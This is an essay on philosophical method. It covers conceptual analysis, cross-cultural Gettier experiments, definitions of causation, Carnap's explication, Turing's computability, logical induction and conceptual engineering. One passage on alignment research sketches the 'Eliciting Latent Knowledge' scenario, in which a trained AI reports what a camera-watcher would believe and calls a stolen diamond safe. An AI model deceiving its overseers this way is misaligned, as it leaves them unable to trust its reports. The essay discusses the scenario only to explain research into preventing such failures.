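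Commenters on the post thought Muehlhauser had misdescribed the method. The one who learned about circles pointed out that a precise rule can be useful whether or not it is in anyone's brain. For example, someone allergic to fish who has always thought of whales as fish can learn from a good definition that whale meat is probably safe. Muehlhauser granted that such definitions can be useful and said he had never denied it. But he maintained that twentieth-century analysts had mostly taken concepts to be mental representations, and this is the view the experiments cast doubt on.

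In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, part of a series of posts on metaethics, Luke Muehlhauser recommended stipulating several meanings for a disputed word and answering the question separately for each. He thought the astronomers who defined "planet" in 2006 did better than they would have by consulting folk opinion. But he recognized that this would not help someone who wants to do what is right and is unsure what she means by "right", because telling her to pick a definition ignores her problem. He wanted researchers to help her by working out the mental processes behind her question, which is close to Yudkowsky's procedure for dissolving a question.

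### Whether people agree about the cases

Muehlhauser's other main argument, in *Intuitions Aren't Shared That Way* (2012), was that people's judgments about cases differ by culture and gender. The best-known evidence came from *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001), in which Weinberg, Nichols and Stich gave students at Rutgers University a Gettier-style story. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to choose whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes" that Jill drives an American car.

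| Students' background | Answered "really knows" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 17 of 66 | 26% |
| East Asian | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| Indian subcontinent | 14 of 23 | 61% |

Weinberg and colleagues used these figures in an argument about how people ought to form beliefs. If a philosopher's method starts from judgments about cases, and different groups judge the cases differently, the method will produce different standards of knowledge for each group. A Western professor would then need some reason to prefer the standards built from Western judgments. Weinberg and colleagues called their results preliminary and claimed only to have shifted the burden of proof.

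The two smaller groups had 23 members each, and all the students answered in English at an American university. Later studies by Jennifer Nagel and colleagues, by Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan, and by Hamid Seyedsayamdost looked for the cultural difference and did not find it. Stich himself helped test it more thoroughly in *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015), which surveyed 521 people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, each in their own language. In one story, a hospital tells Paul that it has admitted a Mary Jones, and he concludes that his wife Mary is in hospital. The patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife is in a different hospital after a heart attack.

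The team dropped participants who did not think the characters' beliefs were justified, since Gettier's argument needs justified beliefs, which left 245. When participants had to choose between "he knows" and "he feels like he knows but doesn't actually know", between 65% and 95% denied knowledge in the two Gettier stories, and the four countries did not differ significantly. When asked simply whether the character knew, most of the Bengali speakers in the Indian sample said that he did. Machery and colleagues suspected that the usual Bengali word for knowing, *jáná*, also covers something closer to believing. This is plausible, but the question with two options, on which the countries agreed, also reminds people that one can feel sure and be wrong. Critics had already complained that a similar question in Nagel's study encouraged participants to deny knowledge.

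In 2017 a larger team, including Machery and Stich, used the hospital story at 24 sites in 17 languages and kept responses from 2,230 of the 2,838 people surveyed. *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* reports that location still affected answers to the simple question. People at 15 of the sites were more likely than the French participants to share Gettier's verdict. Gender made no difference, although Muehlhauser had reported a large gap between men and women on a similar story. People who did well on a short test of reflective thinking, with puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer, were more likely to deny that Paul knew.

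The largest of these studies, by Hall and colleagues, had 4,724 participants in 19 regions and used three stories. Participants were 1.86 times as likely to attribute knowledge in an ordinary case of justified true belief as in a Gettier case. The difference was smallest in the story of a man who correctly identifies an animal among many lookalikes of another species. This story resembles the case of the driver among the fake barns, which philosophers had used to reject a whole family of definitions. In *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey report that some differences between types of Gettier case were not the same in India and the United States.

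The sharp division reported in 2001 has not held up, and Gettier's basic verdict seems widespread. It is also old, since in the eighth century the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a man who mistakes a swarm of insects for smoke and concludes, correctly but by luck, that there is a fire. But the later studies give stronger evidence of agreement about some cases than about others, so an analyst who relies on a delicate case cannot assume that everyone shares the verdict.

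Some defenders say that the experiments miss the point because philosophers do not use intuitions as evidence. In a comment on Muehlhauser's 2012 post, a philosopher named Richard wrote that the evidence is the fact that Smith does not know about the coins, and that his own intuition about the case is merely a fact about himself. Similarly, a geologist cites the age of a rock, not her belief about its age. But other geologists can date the rock again if they doubt her. Richard accepted that only people who judge the case correctly gain the evidence, and people who disagree with him have no obvious way to check whether they or he judged it correctly.

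Another commenter suspected that participants were interpreting the word "know" differently, and so were answering different questions. The Bengali results lend this some support. The philosopher Richard Moran jokingly proposed that experimenters let participants ask for clarification, then assign them reading and comment on their essays, which would amount to teaching a philosophy class.

### Two rock-throwers and the definition of a cause

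Researchers followed the same process with mathematical definitions of causation. In one test case, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle was. Nearly everyone says that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and that Billy's did not. But Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers, so a cause cannot simply be something without which the effect would not have happened.

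Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, and Judea Pearl, who did much to develop the mathematics of causal reasoning, analyzed such cases using structural equations. Each variable in a model has an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. To find out what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, one replaces the equation for that action with the new value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

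The simplest model of the bottle has one equation: it shatters if Suzy throws or Billy throws. The two children play identical parts in it, so no definition could tell them apart. Halpern and Pearl therefore added variables for the hits:

- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit
- Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

Their 2001 definition allows other variables to be fixed, even at values they did not actually have, before asking whether the effect depends on the suspected cause. If Billy is fixed as not throwing, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, but if Suzy is fixed as not throwing, it depends on Billy's. To exclude Billy's throw, the definition also requires that the effect still occur when variables between the suspected cause and the effect return to their actual values. Billy did not actually hit the bottle, so when that variable returns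 to its actual value and Suzy is still fixed as not throwing, the bottle survives even though Billy throws. His throw therefore fails the test, while Suzy's passes.

In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl published a counterexample to the 2001 definition. One man loads a second man's gun, but the second man doesn't shoot. A third man shoots a prisoner with his own gun, and the prisoner dies. Under the model's equation, the prisoner dies if the first man loads and the second shoots, or if the third shoots. If we fix the second man as shooting and the third as not shooting, the death depends on the loading. The definition therefore counts loading a gun that nobody fired as a cause of the death.

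Halpern and Pearl's 2005 revision requires the effect to occur even if only some of the fixed variables keep their altered values. If the third man holds his fire and the second man, as in the actual case, doesn't shoot, the prisoner lives even though the first man loaded the gun. The loading therefore no longer counts as a cause.

Halpern simplified the definition in 2015 by allowing other variables to be fixed only at their actual values. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause, because if we hold fixed that Billy did not hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break. A drawback is that if two arsonists each drop a match, and either match alone would have burned down the forest, neither match by itself counts as a cause of the fire. Only the two together do, and Halpern calls each match part of a cause.

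Other cases suggest that equations are not enough. A bodyguard puts an antidote in his employer's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. The employer survives if the assassin refrains or the bodyguard gives the antidote, which has the same form as "the forest burns if the first match falls or the second does". Most people would say that each match helped to cause the fire and that the antidote did nothing. No definition based only on the equations can give both answers. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock responded by adding a ranking of how normal different situations are.

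This debate has an advantage over the one about knowledge, because anyone can calculate what each definition implies for a given model. But people still have to choose the variables, as the two models of the bottle show, and they still judge the result by whether it matches what they would call a cause. In 2010 Clark Glymour and colleagues objected that researchers were generalizing from a tiny, haphazard sample of cases. An effect can depend on four yes-or-no variables in 65,536 ways, and philosophers have told stories about only a few. Glymour's group also doubted that the philosophers' verdicts had any special authority, a complaint also made about case judgments in decision theory.

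### Counterexamples in alignment research

Some alignment researchers similarly propose an idea, look for counterexamples and revise it. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described his version of this process in *My research methodology* (2021). He thinks of an algorithm for training an AI system safely, then tries to tell a plausible story in which the algorithm produces a system that works against its users. If he finds one, he changes the algorithm or abandons it. The story need not be likely, because he is looking for a method that would work even in the worst case.

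*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report he wrote later that year with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, has a good example. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners want it to tell them truthfully whether the diamond is still there. One proposal is to train it on many situations where people know the answer. The counterexample is a system that learns to say whatever a person watching the cameras would believe. It answers every training question correctly, but if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the system reports that the diamond is safe.

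A critic can reject Gettier's counterexample by saying that Smith does know about the coins, but nobody can save the training proposal by calling the diamond "safe", because it is gone. People can dispute whether training could produce such a system, and further theory or experiments may help to settle that. Christiano's loop therefore depends much less on judgments about words. Researchers still have to recognize a failure when they imagine one, which is easy when a diamond is missing. It would be harder if the proposal were to make a system "corrigible" or to limit its "impact", since researchers might agree on what the system did but disagree about whether it was a failure.

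A LessWrong proposal to bring conceptual analysis into AI alignment was aimed at words like these. Its author wanted at least one person to review the philosophical literature full-time for the safety community, and thought someone with fewer technical skills could do it. The project would start by listing the concepts that matter for safety, then closely study what philosophers had written about each, and then try to bring the results into technical papers. The author hoped that a small set of concepts might be enough, if an AI system that properly understood them would accept correction on the rest.

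The author did not assume that every concept has a tidy definition. A concept might turn out to have a simple core that programmers could formalize, or to be several concepts under one name, as with cardinal and ordinal numbers. It might also be a tangle, in which case developers would probably have to let a system learn it from examples. One commenter on the post asked how anybody would turn the idea into a job, and the author suggested starting with a review of what analytic philosophers had written about honesty. Another linked to an essay arguing that conceptual analysis had been a complete failure.

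## Explication, or replacing a vague concept with an exact one

Conceptual analysts usually give up a definition when it clashes with a firm judgment about a case. Rudolf Carnap was willing to overrule the judgment if the new concept was more useful. He called this method explication and explained it most fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The vague concept is the explicandum, and the exact concept that replaces it is the explicatum.

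### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap's first step was to clarify the explicandum informally. Someone who proposes an explication says which use of a word she has in mind, with examples of what she means to include and leave out. When the logician Alfred Tarski looked for an exact concept of truth, for instance, he was interested in true sentences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap points out, "true friend" would need an explication of its own. The next step is to propose an exact concept, which Carnap judged by four criteria:

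- Similarity: people can use the explicatum in most of the cases where they have used the explicandum, though Carnap permitted "considerable differences".
- Exactness: explicit rules govern its use and connect it with other scientific concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it supports many general statements, which are laws if the concept is empirical and theorems if it is logical.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three criteria allow.

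All four are matters of degree. One of Carnap's examples was warmth. The word "warm" sorts things into two groups with a blurred boundary, and "warmer than" puts them in order. Temperature assigns each thing a number, which lets physicists state laws, such as that the volume of a gas at constant pressure is proportional to its absolute temperature. Temperature also departs from the original sensation. A room at 18 degrees feels warm to someone coming in from the snow and cool to someone coming out of a sauna, but both accept the thermometer's reading.

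The departure is larger in the case of fish. Carnap took the everyday concept to cover animals that live in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower class, which he called Piscis: cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life. Including whales would have been closer to everyday usage, but the animals in the narrower class share many more properties besides those that define it, so a zoologist can predict much more about an animal from knowing that it belongs to the class.

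Many zoologists have since revised their classification again, and now recognize only groups that contain all the descendants of a common ancestor. Because a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a trout, any such group that includes both fish also includes the cow. Carnap's method allows for this kind of revision, since an explicatum can later become the explicandum of a new explication. It also allows two explicata of the same concept to coexist for different purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap held that no explicatum is the "correct" one.

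Carnap's own subject in the book was how evidence confirms a hypothesis, and there his method cleared up a real confusion. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that some plausible principles about confirmation lead to the conclusion that every statement confirms every other. A version of the argument goes as follows:

1. A coin's landing heads confirms the claim "the coin landed heads and Brazil will win the next World Cup", because it establishes half of it.
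2. Whatever confirms a claim also confirms anything that follows from it.
3. "Brazil will win the next World Cup" follows from the combined claim, so the coin's landing heads confirms that Brazil will win.

Carnap's remedy was to separate two concepts of confirmation. Evidence E *absolutely* confirms a hypothesis H if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some chosen threshold. E *incrementally* confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H without that evidence. If Brazil's chance of winning is 10%, the coin's landing heads raises the probability of the combined claim from 5% to 10%. This confirms the claim incrementally but not absolutely, since 10% is below any reasonable threshold. Neither concept makes both steps correct, because the principle in step 2 holds for absolute confirmation but not for incremental confirmation. Whatever follows from a claim is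 at least as probable as the claim, but its probability may not have risen, and Brazil's own chance stays at 10%.

Carnap admitted in the preface to the second edition that he had confused the two concepts in parts of the first. A reader who knows the distinction can see where the argument goes wrong, much as Soares at twenty could see what was wrong with subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation.

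### Turing's account of computation

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that would decide whether any given formula in a basic language of logic is valid. Anyone who found such a method could have presented it without defining "method" exactly. But proving that no such method exists requires a claim about all possible methods, and therefore an exact concept of a method, which Alan Turing supplied in 1936.

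Turing considered what a "computer", which then meant a person who did calculations, can do in a single step with pencil and squared paper. She writes one symbol in each square, chosen from a finite list because she could not tell infinitely many symbols apart. She can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance, and she has a finite number of "states of mind". The symbols she sees and her state of mind determine what she does next. She can change a symbol, shift her attention by a limited distance, or enter a new state. A Turing machine does the same things on a strip of squares, following a fixed table of instructions. Turing proposed that whatever a person can calculate by following rules, some Turing machine can calculate too.

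The exact concept made it possible to prove that some problems have no method of solution. The following argument is a later form of one of Turing's. Suppose a program could predict, for every program, whether it would eventually stop if given its own text as input. We could then write a second program that runs the predictor on whatever program it receives, then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". If we give this second program its own text, the prediction is wrong either way, so no such predictor can exist. Turing used a result of this kind to show that Hilbert and Ackermann's problem had no solution. Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion shortly before, using a different definition of a method.

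Nobody has proved that Turing's concept matches the informal one, and in the ordinary sense nobody could, because a proof needs exact statements of both concepts. Turing wrote that any argument for the match would have to appeal to intuition, and would therefore be "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". He offered three arguments: he described how a person calculates, showed that his machines could compute large classes of numbers, including π, and showed that his definition agreed with Church's. Definitions by Kurt Gödel and Emil Post also gave the same functions. Giving the machine several strips or a two-dimensional sheet does not enlarge what it can compute. In ninety years, nobody has produced a generally accepted example of a calculation that a person could carry out by rule and a Turing machine could not.

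Several definitions could agree because their inventors had all overlooked the same thing. Gödel had found Church's proposal unconvincing, but Turing's description of the person with the pencil changed his mind. That description gives a reason to expect the definitions to agree. Logicians including Robin Gandy and Wilfried Sieg later stated the limits on such a person, or on a mechanical device, as axioms and derived Turing's conclusion from them. A reader still has to judge whether the axioms fit the informal concept, but each axiom is easier to judge than the whole claim.

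Turing's concept of computability is probably explication's strongest success. It is exact and fairly simple, and a large part of computer science consists of theorems about it. It is also very similar to the informal concept, except that it counts a function as computable even if working out a single value would take longer than the age of the universe. Many people would say that nobody can compute such a function. Computer scientists later introduced a stricter concept for practical purposes, computability in polynomial time, which requires a program whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input.

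Soares's talk of cleaving nature at its joints suggests that good concepts are there to be discovered. The rival definitions of computation gave the same answer everywhere, which is some evidence that Turing and the others had found something that did not depend on their choices. By contrast, cardinal numbers and numerosities, two ways of measuring the size of infinite collections, give different answers about whether there are as many squares as whole numbers.

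### Whether explication changes the subject

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept with an exact one does not solve a typical philosophical problem, because it "change[s] the subject". He wrote that offering a scientific definition to someone who wants to understand an everyday concept is like offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

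Mark Pinder argued in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy* (2020) that "changes the subject" is an unfair summary of Strawson's objection. Strawson also demanded, more specifically, that anyone using an exact concept to clear up a puzzle that arose from a vague one show where the two concepts agree and differ. This requires an accurate description of the vague concept, so the philosopher still has to study ordinary usage. Carnap's treatment of confirmation meets this demand quite well, because he could say which of the ordinary principles went with which of his two concepts.

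Carnap replied that many philosophical puzzles arise from the vagueness and ambiguity of ordinary language. He thought that a puzzle that disappears when restated in a more exact language was never a genuine problem. He compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is handy for a hundred purposes. For some purposes, special tools work better, such as a chisel or a microtome, which slices tissue thinly enough for a microscope. He also rejected the idea that constructed languages are mere offshoots of ordinary language. Scientific language became precise gradually, so any line between the two would be arbitrary.

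The comparison with tools works when people agree on what a concept is for. Zoologists wanted to make predictions about animals, and Piscis was better for that than "fish". A philosopher could define "deserves punishment" exactly, as "is such that punishing him would reduce theft", and economists might find this definition fruitful. But someone who asks whether a thief deserves punishment may already know that punishing him would reduce theft and still wonder whether it would be fair. The exact concept doesn't help her answer that question, so Strawson's complaint seems right in her case.

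Even when the purpose is clear, the criteria of similarity and fruitfulness can conflict. If an explicatum were exactly like the explicandum, people could learn nothing new from it, but if it is too different, the discoveries they make with it are about something else. Some of Carnap's readers think this conflict is related to Langford's paradox of analysis. Carnap knew the paradox and avoided it by dropping the requirement that the two concepts be identical, but he did not say how much similarity was enough.

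The history of logic shows how making a concept more exact can exclude arguments that people had used. Greek debaters used many kinds of argument, including analogies and examples. Aristotle defined a deduction as an argument whose conclusion follows by necessity from what the speaker has laid down, which excluded most of these. His formal system covered fewer arguments still, because it dealt only with sentences of forms such as "All A is B" and "Some A is not B". Turing's case suggests that the conflict need not be severe, since mathematicians learned a great deal from his concept, which conflicts with hardly any of their judgments about particular calculations.

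### Logical induction as an explication

Logical induction, one of the successes on Soares's list, is worth examining in the same way. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues wanted an account of good reasoning about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Mathematicians often regard such statements as probable. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers in 2013, the MIRI team felt tempted to put more confidence in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two). They asked how much more confidence the bound justified.

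Standard probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about a mathematical claim that a reasoner has not yet worked out. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone who follows the theory must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated it. In effect, the theory assumes that a reasoner has already drawn every logical consequence of what she knows.

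It was unclear what would count as a solution, so Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that various writers had thought a good reasoner should have. This corresponds to Carnap's step of clarifying the explicandum. They traced one property, that a reasoner should not be certain of a mathematical statement without a proof, to Carnap's book on probability.

The exact concept uses a market. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language, and the price stands for the probability she gives that sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved theorems. A trader is a rule that sets how many shares to buy or sell each day, given the prices so far. The trader is "efficiently computable" if a program can work out its strategy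 for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

Let Tₙ stand for the trader's dealings on day n, including the cash it pays or receives. Let W be any way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences that fits the theorems proved by day n and the rules for words such as "not" and "or". Then

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

is what the trader's holdings are worth if W is correct. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all such W, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. In other words, it can gain without bound while its possible losses stay bounded. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

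A trader can profit from a reasoner whose prices are inconsistent. Suppose that she prices Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, at 40 cents and its negation at 50 cents. One of the two must be true, so the prices should add up to a dollar. Suppose also that a trader buys 1 − p − q shares of each sentence every day, where p and q are the two prices. At these prices it buys a tenth of a share of each, which costs 9 cents in total. The tenth of a share in the true sentence is worth 10 cents, so the trader gains a cent a day without knowing anything about Goldbach's conjecture.

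The day's gain is always (1 − p − q)². If the prices add up to more than a dollar, 1 − p − q is negative and the trader sells shares instead of buying them. The trader never loses, so it exploits the market unless the sum of these squares over all days is finite. For a logical inductor the sum must therefore be finite, so p + q must converge to 1.

The traders' orders have to vary continuously with the prices, which prevents a paradox. The paradox would come from sentences such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today", which is true and worth buying if its price is below 50 cents, and false and worth selling otherwise. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the reasoner would have no safe price to announce. Because the trader's orders must change gradually, there is a price at which it neither buys nor sells. Garrabrant and colleagues used this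 fact to construct prices that no trader on an endless list can exploit. Their main theorem is that for any process of deduction, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion.

They also proved that every logical inductor has the following properties, among others:

- The price of each sentence settles towards a limit, and the limits obey the laws of probability. Provable sentences go to 1 and refutable ones to 0.
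- If an efficient program can write down an endless list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if the proofs are far too long for anybody to have found them by then.
- If the digits of π are unpredictable to efficient methods, the reasoner learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10% for digits far beyond those she can calculate.
- Among sentences that she prices at about 80%, about 80% are true, provided that the share of true ones settles down at all.
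- The price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute does not go to 0 or 1.
- The reasoner learns what her own current probabilities are, and learns to trust her future probabilities more than her present ones.

The second and most striking property can be seen with a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof that it does, and that takes longer and longer to run. A logical inductor comes to assign high probability to each new output being one of the three numbers, long before anybody could check by running the program. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, as many of the theorems Ramanujan announced without proof turned out to be right.

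The algorithm has twelve of the seventeen properties on the list. The team designed it to have only two of them, being computable and not being exploitable by any efficient trader, and the other ten followed. This is close to what Carnap meant by fruitfulness in a logical concept, and Garrabrant and colleagues took it as evidence that the criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts. The criterion is exact and its central idea is simple, though they described some choices in the detailed definition of a trader as somewhat arbitrary.

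Logical induction does worst on similarity to the informal concept. A reasoner should approach certainty about a general statement as she sees it confirmed in every instance, and logical induction lacks this property. No computable method can have it and also be consistent in the limit, so the failure comes from a conflict within the informal concept. Other omissions are harder to excuse. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it does not decide which questions are worth thinking about. It is also unclear how well the algorithm handles questions about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. A shorter paper by the same team, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), calls logical induction a "partial solution".

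The team's opening question also remains open. The criterion concerns only what happens in the long run, so a logical inductor would still meet it if somebody changed all its prices for the first billion days. The criterion therefore doesn't determine how much more confident Zhang's bound should make a mathematician this year. Soares thought logical inductors gave "at least a clue" about why people say "probably" in mathematics, but not a full answer to how such reasoning works.

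Changing the details of a Turing machine does not change the class of computable functions, but replacing the polynomial-time limit on traders in logical induction with a stricter one gives a different, weaker class of reasoners. Logical induction is therefore a family of concepts, and someone has to choose among them. "Logical Induction" uses polynomial time partly for mathematical convenience.

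### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

Three years before that paper, Luke Muehlhauser used the study of causation as a model for the kind of progress MIRI hoped to make, in MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*. Philosophers argued for centuries about whether people can learn what causes what, and gradually made ideas such as probability and correlation more precise. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that finds such causes in seconds.

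Muehlhauser thought each part of the problem of building a "Friendly AI", the older name for an aligned one, lay somewhere along the same path. One part seemed to have become mathematics. Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "superrationality", that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, had led to the theorems about cooperating programs. Other parts had barely started. Researchers had stated simplified versions of the problem of how a system could rewrite itself and keep its goals, but only to learn from them, and did not claim to have solved the original problem.

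Muehlhauser cautioned that people are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering, but much less good at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". His example was Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. Some very sophisticated thinkers had claimed that it solved the problem of how to learn from experience, but he said that for subtle reasons it does not. He did not list the reasons, but work on logical induction suggests one, which is that Solomonoff's method assumes unlimited time to work out what each hypothesis implies. He feared that an oversight like this could be fatal if it went into the design of the first AI able to improve itself.

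Carnap would not have objected to an explicatum merely because it left out part of the original concept. Zoologists lost nothing they needed when they stopped counting whales as fish. Muehlhauser worries that developers may not find out in time whether they have left out something they needed. A strong theorem can increase this risk if people think it settles the original question.

Eight years later, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi criticized Muehlhauser's path in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), writing that "what matters is deconfusion, not formalization". He would have welcomed a mathematical version, but he thought informal work often helped more. He also thought that few people in the field still hoped to turn all of philosophy into mathematics and then build an aligned AI from the result.

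Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Muehlhauser had claimed only that research begins with fuzzy ideas and puzzles and then tries to make them more formal. Bensinger also pointed out that Pearl's work was a case of deconfusion about causation, and much more than a translation into symbols. He agreed that "deconfusion" was the clearer name for the goal.

Shimi conceded that he had exaggerated, but he described a real effect of MIRI's style. He and people he mentored had come away thinking that they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute to alignment. He wrote that formal models look so much more like serious research than the hazy intuitions behind them that researchers can forget the models are meant to clarify those intuitions. He also thought Pearl's example was less secure than it looked, because Scott Garrabrant, the lead author of *Logical Induction*, had since developed a theory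 called finite factored sets that casts doubt on some of Pearl's assumptions. So even a formal account that led to working software might not use the right concepts.

Shimi and Bensinger agreed about more than their opening remarks suggest, but they differed over how MIRI's formal problems related to alignment. Shimi had the impression that the aim was to build a perfectly rational AI. Bensinger answered that MIRI's researchers had tried to sketch how to align an AI, had immediately run into difficulties with self-reference and counterfactuals, and had worked on these to get them out of the way. He compared them to someone who is confused about whether chess is computable at all. Clearing up that confusion does not produce a good chess program, but a person who still has it is unlikely to look for one in the right places.

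## Conceptual engineering, and deconfusion for a purpose

Carnap wanted exact concepts mainly for science. Conceptual engineers also design concepts for other purposes, including political ones, and may accept an inexact concept if it serves their purpose. This makes them closer than Carnap was to deconfusion as Adam Shimi described it in 2021. Shimi thought researchers should clarify a concept with some purpose in mind, and he treated a formal definition as only one way to do so.

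### New concepts, repaired concepts and the words for them

Chalmers defines conceptual engineering as designing, evaluating and implementing concepts. People design a concept by giving a definition, some clear examples or rules for reasoning with it. They evaluate it by asking how well it serves a certain purpose, and implement it by using it and persuading others to use it.

Chalmers distinguishes making new concepts from repairing old ones. Herman Cappelen, whose book *Fixing Language* (2018) shaped much of the current debate, defined conceptual engineering as assessing and improving defective ways of representing things. Chalmers finds this too narrow, like defining bridge engineering as the repair of bridges. Miranda Fricker introduced a new concept, "epistemic injustice", for cases such as a jury disbelieving a witness because of his race. Kevin Scharp set out to repair the ordinary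 concept of truth, which he argued is inconsistent, by proposing two concepts to replace it.

An engineer must also choose whether to keep an old word or use a different one. Chalmers thinks the choice makes no difference in principle for theoretical purposes, because people can state the same claims with either word. In practice it can matter a great deal. A legislature could give same-sex couples "civil unions" or extend "marriage" to them, and only "marriage" carries that word's standing and associations. But reusing a word leaves several meanings in circulation at once. A new word also partly avoids Strawson's complaint about changing the subject, since the engineer can admit that the subject is new and say why it is interesting.

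Chalmers often sees no need to choose between concepts. He thinks that most philosophical words are associated with several useful concepts, each suited to a different role, and that few old concepts are bad enough to abandon.

### Haslanger's account of gender

Sally Haslanger's account of gender, published in 2000, is the best-known example of a concept revised for a stated aim. She wanted a concept that would help people understand and fight injustice. In simplified form, she proposed that someone is a woman when:

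1. other people systematically subordinate her, for example economically, legally or socially;
2. they single her out for this treatment because of bodily features, real or imagined, that they take as evidence of a female role in reproduction.

A man is someone whom people privilege on corresponding grounds.

A conceptual analyst would soon offer the counterexample of a queen whom nobody subordinates, who fails the first condition although everyone calls her a woman. Haslanger could accept this result because she wasn't trying to describe ordinary usage. Her definition also implies that a just society would have females but no women in her sense, and she regarded such a society as the goal.

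In 2016 Katharine Jenkins raised an objection that Haslanger could not set aside so easily, because it appealed to feminist aims. Some trans women do not meet Haslanger's definition, because the people around them do not see them as having a female role in reproduction. Jenkins argued that a feminist concept of woman should include them, and proposed two concepts, one for a social position and one for gender identity. Chalmers adds that someone who considers the biological concept unjust for social purposes might still want it for medicine.

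### Who controls what a word means

Cappelen doubts that anyone can carry out a revision like Haslanger's on purpose. He starts from semantic externalism, the view that a speaker's own beliefs and definitions do not settle what her words mean. Hilary Putnam, who helped develop this view, admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. When he said "elm", he still referred to elms, because some people in his community could tell them apart.

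According to Cappelen, meanings depend on experts, a word's history, complex patterns of use and what the world is like. Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, quote his conclusion that these factors are too messy to grasp fully and "are not within our control". He therefore thinks "there isn't really any engineering" in conceptual engineering, though he expects people to keep trying and thinks they should.

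In 2020, Max Deutsch turned the worry into a dilemma, arguing that conceptual engineering is either infeasible or trivial. Suppose a philosopher wants to revise "free will". If she hopes to change what the words mean in English, she has no feasible way to do it. If she only announces what she will mean by them in her own paper, she can easily do it, but authors have always done that and it needs no new method.

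Steffen Koch replied that there is no such dilemma. Some versions of externalism allow meanings to change, and under these a community has what he calls "collective long-range control". If enough people keep using a word as though it had a new meaning, it eventually acquires that meaning. Philosophers often cite the example of "Madagascar", which seems to have been a name for part of the African mainland until Europeans misapplied it to the island.

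Nobody planned that change, so it shows that use can shift a meaning, but not that anyone can do so deliberately. The 2006 redefinition of "planet" comes closer to showing that, but astronomers had an organisation with the authority to decide, and other people were used to deferring to them about planets. Someone revising "woman" or "free will" has no such organisation and can't rely on such deference.

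Several philosophers doubt that meaning is what matters in conceptual engineering. Jennifer Nado imagines a god who reveals that "marriage" can only refer to unions of a man and a woman, whatever people do with the word. She thinks reformers would keep persuading others to classify same-sex couples as married. Chalmers agrees that changing how people use a word is usually enough, and considers this the hardest part. He has occasionally managed it, mostly with technical terms in small academic communities. In *How Not to Change the Subject*, Haslanger (2020) says that debates about whether conceptual engineering is possible are confusing because the participants start from such different accounts.

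The other half of Deutsch's dilemma seems weaker, at least for research, because a useful definition may be hard to find even though announcing it is easy. Turing could have announced many definitions of "method", but almost none would have let him show that Hilbert and Ackermann's problem had no solution.

### Keeping the topic by keeping the function

Even a revision that everyone adopts might change the subject, though subjects can apparently survive large changes. When people stopped counting whales as fish, they thought they had learned something about fish. Koch and colleagues summarise Sarah Sawyer's discussion of this example, in which she concludes that a topic can stay the same while the set of things a word applies to changes radically.

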